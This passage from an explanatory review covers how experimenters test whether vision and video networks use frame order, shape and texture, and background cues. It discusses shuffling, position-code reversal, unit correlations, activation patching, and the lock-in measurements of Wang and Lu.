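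The claim about architecture has stronger evidence against it. *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL, one of the eight models, on questions about things like direction and the order of events. The model receives frames in sequence, along with position codes, which are numbers that mark each frame's place in time. Reversing only the codes lowered the probability of the right answer by 1.1 to 1.8 points. Reversing the frames while each kept its original code lowered it by up to 15.5 points. The model can therefore use frame order, but an experimenter who changed only the codes could have missed this, because the sequence seems to make up for wrong codes. Testing a fully reversed clip, with both the sequence and the codes wrong, would complete the factorial design.

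Other evidence suggests that the same model often fails to use information it encodes. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that a decoder using activations from the model's image-processing part could tell forward from reversed clips with 73.1 per cent accuracy, while a decoder using activations near the output was about 20 percentage points less accurate. The two decoders received different kinds of input, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the model also described reversed videos as playing forwards.

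The emotion results therefore support the narrower claim that Qwen3-VL, and probably Gemini 2.5 Flash, depend little on frame order when naming emotions in these clips. A better positive control would be to give the same models the same clips and sampled frames, but ask them whether the expression grows stronger or weaker. If shuffling the frames lowered accuracy on that question and left the emotion scores unchanged, neither the sampling nor a general insensitivity to order could explain the null result.

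## From behaviour to the units inside the network

By changing inputs and comparing outputs, an experimenter can learn that a network uses frame order, but not how it computes its answer from that order. Different computations can produce the same outputs. Take two simple detectors of rightward motion. Each receives *a*, the brightness of one pixel in the previous frame, and *b*, the brightness of its right-hand neighbour in the current frame, both relative to the average brightness. When a light or dark patch moves one pixel to the right, *a* and *b* have the same sign, so their product is positive. The first detector multiplies them. The second squares their sum and their difference and subtracts one square from the other, much as a motion-energy filter does:

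[(*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²] / 4 = *ab*

The two detectors give the same output for every input, so manipulating the input can't distinguish them, but their internal units differ. When *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, both detectors output zero, but the second contains two squaring units, each with an activation of 4, and the first contains none.

More often, two computations agree only on the inputs that someone has tried. For example, the 2018 driving network's steering fits both an optical flow filter and a comparison of the first and last frames. The difference matters in practice because the two may fail on different new inputs.

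### Similar scores from different sources of order

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) found such a difference between two families of video models, Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. The main test was TempCompass, a set of 1,580 multiple-choice questions about 410 videos. Giving the models the full video instead of a single frame raised accuracy by 21 points for Qwen3-VL and 22 for Molmo2, and shuffling the frames lowered it by 15 and 17. On questions about how something changes, such as its colour, shuffling lowered accuracy by 37 points for both families. By these measures, the two families use frame order in much the same way.

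However, the models receive the frame order from two sources, the sequence of the frames and their position codes. Like Shi and colleagues, Rahman reversed the frames but let each keep its original code. In a clip whose background changed from pink to blue, the frames now ran from blue to pink while the codes still indicated pink to blue. Qwen3-VL answered "blue to pink" and Molmo2 answered "pink to blue". When Rahman reversed the codes as well, Molmo2 described the reversed clips correctly. This shows that it could process reversed clips and that the codes alone had changed its answer.

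Rahman compared each answer with the correct answers for the forward and reversed clips, to test whether a model was following the reversed frames or was just confused by them. Qwen3-VL gave the correct answer for the reversed clip 2.4 times as often as expected by chance.

The models' designs suggest a reason. In Qwen3-VL, each piece of the input can draw only on earlier pieces, so the sequence itself affects the computation. In Molmo2, all the image pieces can draw on one another, so the codes have to convey the order. Shi and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-VL depends much more on the sequence than on the codes, but the Molmo2 result shows that this does not hold for video models in general. Rahman needed access to the models' internals to separate the two sources, because playing a video backwards reverses both together.

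### Estimating how many units respond to a cue

One way to narrow the gap between behaviour and mechanism is to record a network's units while it processes manipulated inputs. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, did this with pairs of images that share one property. They repainted photographs of single objects with five textures. Two versions of the same photograph share a shape but not a texture, while photographs of different objects repainted with the same texture share only the texture. If a unit responds to shape, its activations for the two images of a shape pair should rise and fall together across many pairs. The correlation for unit *i* measures this:

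ρᵢ = Cov(*z*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ′) / √[Var(*z*ᵢ) Var(*z*ᵢ′)]

Here *z*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ′ are the unit's activations for the two images. Islam and colleagues used the correlations of the 2,048 units in a network's last stage to estimate the number of units for each property.

| Network | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 536 | 477 |
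| BagNet, patches of 33 pixels | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet, patches of 9 pixels | 276 | 841 |

The first two rows match the networks' behaviour, since the network trained on repainted photographs also gives far more shape answers under cue conflict. The two versions of ResNet-50 had almost the same proportions of shape and texture units in their first three stages, but in the last stage the share of shape units was 17.0 per cent with ordinary training and 26.2 per cent with repainted photographs.

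The network in the last row can only use patches 9 pixels wide, so it cannot detect the outline of a whole object, yet it has 276 shape units by this estimate. So most of ResNet-50's 349 shape units may have nothing to do with whole outlines. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices in the method, and consider them useful mainly for comparing networks.

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, extended the method to video. Their dynamic pairs show the same clip in two artistic styles, so the motion is the same but colours and textures differ. Their static pairs have the same style and frames but a different frame order. If *D* and *S* are the average correlations for dynamic and static pairs, the estimated share of dynamic units is

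share = *e*ᴰ / (*e*ᴰ + *e*ˢ + *e*)

The last term stands for pairs of identical clips, whose correlation is 1. If *D* is 0 and *S* is 1, no unit responds consistently to what the dynamic pairs have in common, yet the formula still gives a dynamic share of 1/(1 + 2*e*), or 15.5 per cent. If *D* is 1 and *S* is 0, the dynamic share is only 42.2 per cent. The shares are therefore an index with a narrow range, not a count of separate units.

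Kowal and colleagues compared two networks, SlowOnly, which takes eight widely spaced frames, and FastOnly, which takes 32 closely spaced ones.

| Training data | SlowOnly, dynamic | SlowOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 21.4% | 38.4% | 27.3% | 30.9% |
| Diving48 | 23.1% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 27.3% |
| Something-Something | 28.2% | 30.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |

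Training on Something-Something produced the largest dynamic shares, consistent with the shuffling experiments on that data set. Diving48 is a data set of dives designed to prevent recognition from static cues, but its results were closer to those of Kinetics. Retraining supported this, because networks trained and tested on shuffled frames lost less accuracy on Diving48 and Kinetics than on Something-Something.

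Kowal and colleagues also classified units one by one, using a correlation of 0.5 as the threshold. This avoids the formula's narrow range. When SlowOnly was trained on Kinetics, some units passed the threshold only for static pairs and others for both static and dynamic pairs, but none passed it only for dynamic pairs. Units that passed only for dynamic pairs did appear when the network was trained on Something-Something.

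The labels "static" and "dynamic" can mislead, however. A unit that measures how much each pixel varies over time, as the driving network's throttle may do, responds equally to ordered and shuffled frames, so this method would label it static. The method could also label a unit that responds to an object's outline as dynamic, because changing the style preserves the outline. This may help explain why I3D, whose filters span several frames, had about the same dynamic share as C2D, whose filters cover one frame at a time. Kowal and colleagues instead conclude that networks like I3D capture little complex motion.

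Neither method shows that the network uses the units it identifies. Islam and colleagues came closer by removing units and testing a decoder that labels every pixel with an object category. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. For the network trained on repainted photographs, the score fell from 53.7 per cent to 25.8 per cent without the 300 units most specific to shape, to 27.9 per cent without 300 texture units, and to 30.1 per cent without 300 units assigned to neither property. Islam and colleagues see the first drop as evidence that the network relies on its shape units, but most of that drop came from losing 300 units of any kind. The test also measured the decoder's output, not the network's own answer.

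### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation replacement, also called activation patching, tests more directly whether the network uses the information in its activations. An experimenter runs the original and edited inputs through the same network and saves the activations, then repeats one run, replacing some activations at a chosen layer with those from the other run. If the output moves towards that of the other run, the copied activations carry information that affects the answer from that layer on. Each copied value comes from a real input, whereas setting units to zero can give them values that no image would produce.

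*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes such experiments on transformers that count objects. Copying the second object's activations from a two-object image's run into a one-object image's run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In middle layers, copying the first object's activations from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the answer from 2 to 1. Both images contain the first object, so by the middle layers its activations must have included information about whether there was a second.

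*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that copying activations may put the network in a state unlike any it normally reaches, and can transfer several correlated variables at once. Replacing the activations may also have no effect if another group of units can do the same job, just as removing one of two redundant cues may leave accuracy unchanged.

### Replacing a cue's region layer by layer

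Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used activation replacement to find how long a cue's influence stays tied to its place in the image. Their main data sets were Waterbirds, where 95 per cent of training images show a bird on a background that matches its type, and UrbanCars, where both the background and an added object indicate the type of car. They reversed the background cue in Waterbirds by keeping the bird's pixels and replacing water with land or land with water, so that the new background indicated the other type of bird.

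They ran both images through the network and mixed the two sets of activations at one layer:

*h*(mixed) = (1 − *M*) *h*(original) + *M* *h*(edited)

The mask *M* is 1 at positions that correspond to the cue's region and 0 elsewhere. The rest of the network then computes an output from the mixture. Let *s* be the output score for the category that the network chose for the original image. Wang and Lu define withdrawability as the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes:

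*W* = [*s*(original) − *s*(mixed)] / [*s*(original) − *s*(edited)]

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 6 on water and 2 on land. If replacing the background's activations at an early layer lowers the score to 2.4, *W* is 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it to 5.6, *W* is 0.1. By the late layer, most of the background's effect no longer depends on the activations at the background's positions.

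Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which editing the image lowered the score by at least 0.5, because *W* means little when there is hardly any effect to undo. They tested each layer separately, at 17 points in ResNet-50 and 13 in the transformer ViT-B/16. They defined lock-in as *W* staying at or below 0.2 for three points in a row. The table gives the median depth at which lock-in began, where 0 is the first tested point and 1 is the last.

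| Data and network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 |

They also measured how much of the difference between the two runs lay inside the cue's region. In 80 to 89 per cent of the pairs where both this share and *W* fell, the share fell first. The cue's traces thus usually spread to other positions while its region still controlled the output. In 6.8 per cent of all pairs, the cue's region kept its control throughout the network.

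Part of the result for ViT-B/16 follows from its design. A standard network of this type computes its answer from a class token, which gathers information from the image patches. Wang and Lu never replaced this token, so replacing patches after the last block cannot change the output. But the design does not determine how early the patches lose control of the output. On Waterbirds, this typically happened around the seventh of 12 blocks.

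ResNet-50 has no class token. Its last block produces a grid of 7 by 7 positions, and the score depends on the average over all 49. Suppose a bird fills nine positions and the background fills the other 40. If *W* were 0.2 at this block, the nine bird positions would account for 80 per cent of the background's effect. This is possible because each position in a late layer combines information from a large part of the image. But such a strong concentration would be surprising enough that other researchers should check it.

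### The controls

Wang and Lu tested whether the pattern of early control followed by a lasting loss was specific to the cue. They used a sham edit, which replaced the background with another of the same kind, such as one stretch of water with another. They also replaced activations in random regions the same size as the cue, and in regions right next to it. Neither the sham edit nor replacing activations in random regions reproduced the pattern. Replacing them in neighbouring regions had an intermediate effect, probably because those activations already included some information about the cue.

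These controls support the early part of the pattern better than the late part. A low *W* in late layers means that replacing the cue's region has little effect, but replacing an irrelevant region should also have little effect. The region controls also required an area as large as the cue that did not overlap with it. No such area exists when a background fills more than half of the image, and Wang and Lu left out pairs without such an area.

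Enlarging the mask tests the late part better, because the cue's influence may have moved slightly beyond the cue's original borders. Larger masks delayed lock-in, but it remained common. The exact depth of lock-in therefore depends on how much of the layer the experimenter replaces. It also depends somewhat on the edited image. When Wang and Lu chose new backgrounds without regard to the type of bird or car, the depths for 2,312 pairs had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the original depths, and the median difference was 0.11 of the network's depth.

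They also trained a separate module to fill the cue's region with estimates of what the activations would be without the cue. For 83 to 91 per cent of pairs with lock-in, the module worked best at a layer before lock-in began. This supports the measured boundary, although the module, like the original replacement, was limited to changing the cue's region.

### What this means for tests that edit only the input

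Wang and Lu show that a cue still influences the output when they replace only its own region partway through the network. The study's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, could suggest that this influence also continues after the cue is edited out of the image, but the experiments do not show that. In the run with the edited image, the original cue never enters the network, and Wang and Lu measure every replacement against the output of that run.

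Editing the input can measure a cue's total effect, subject to the usual problems with side effects, but it cannot show where in the network that effect arises. An experimenter who replaced only the background's positions in a late layer might conclude that the background hardly mattered, even though editing the photograph would show that it did. Heat maps computed from late layers have a related problem, because a highlighted position over the bird may contain information about the water around it.

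### Changing depth signals and motion signals

Some recent experiments change a particular combination of activations instead of a region. A depth decoder predicts depth from a weighted sum of activations, and its weights define a direction along which the activations can vary. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes removing this direction from a vision transformer's activations. Removing it raised the decoder's error much more than removing a random direction did, and partial removal had a graded effect. But the experiment measured the decoder's predictions, so it does not show that the transformer itself uses the direction.

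*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether a direction in a model's activations that represents depth influences the model's answers. In the test images, the apparent size or vertical position of two objects conflicts with their true depth order. The activations could still strongly represent the correct order when the model's answer followed the misleading cue. The experimenters found the depth direction using scenes in which neither size nor position predicted the order, so that it would not simply reflect those cues. They then pushed the activations for the two objects apart along this direction, without changing the image or the model's weights. If this moves the answers towards the true order, the depth information can affect the answer but normally has too little influence to override the misleading cue.

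A similar experiment could test the claim that the driving network steers by optical flow. The experimenter would run a left-turn clip forwards and backwards, then copy the activations of a small group of units from the backward run into the forward run. Steering might be −0.4 for the forward clip and +0.4 for the backward one. If copying the units changes the forward run's steering to +0.3, the group accounts for seven eighths of the difference, provided that copying the same number of randomly chosen units has little effect.

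Even then, the units might compare positions in the first and last frames. To show that they are flow filters, one would also have to record their responses to moving gratings and random dots, and check that the responses still follow the direction and speed of motion when the pattern changes. This is easier in a small network such as MotionNet, where Rideaux and Welchman could trace a speed error to its units' offsets.
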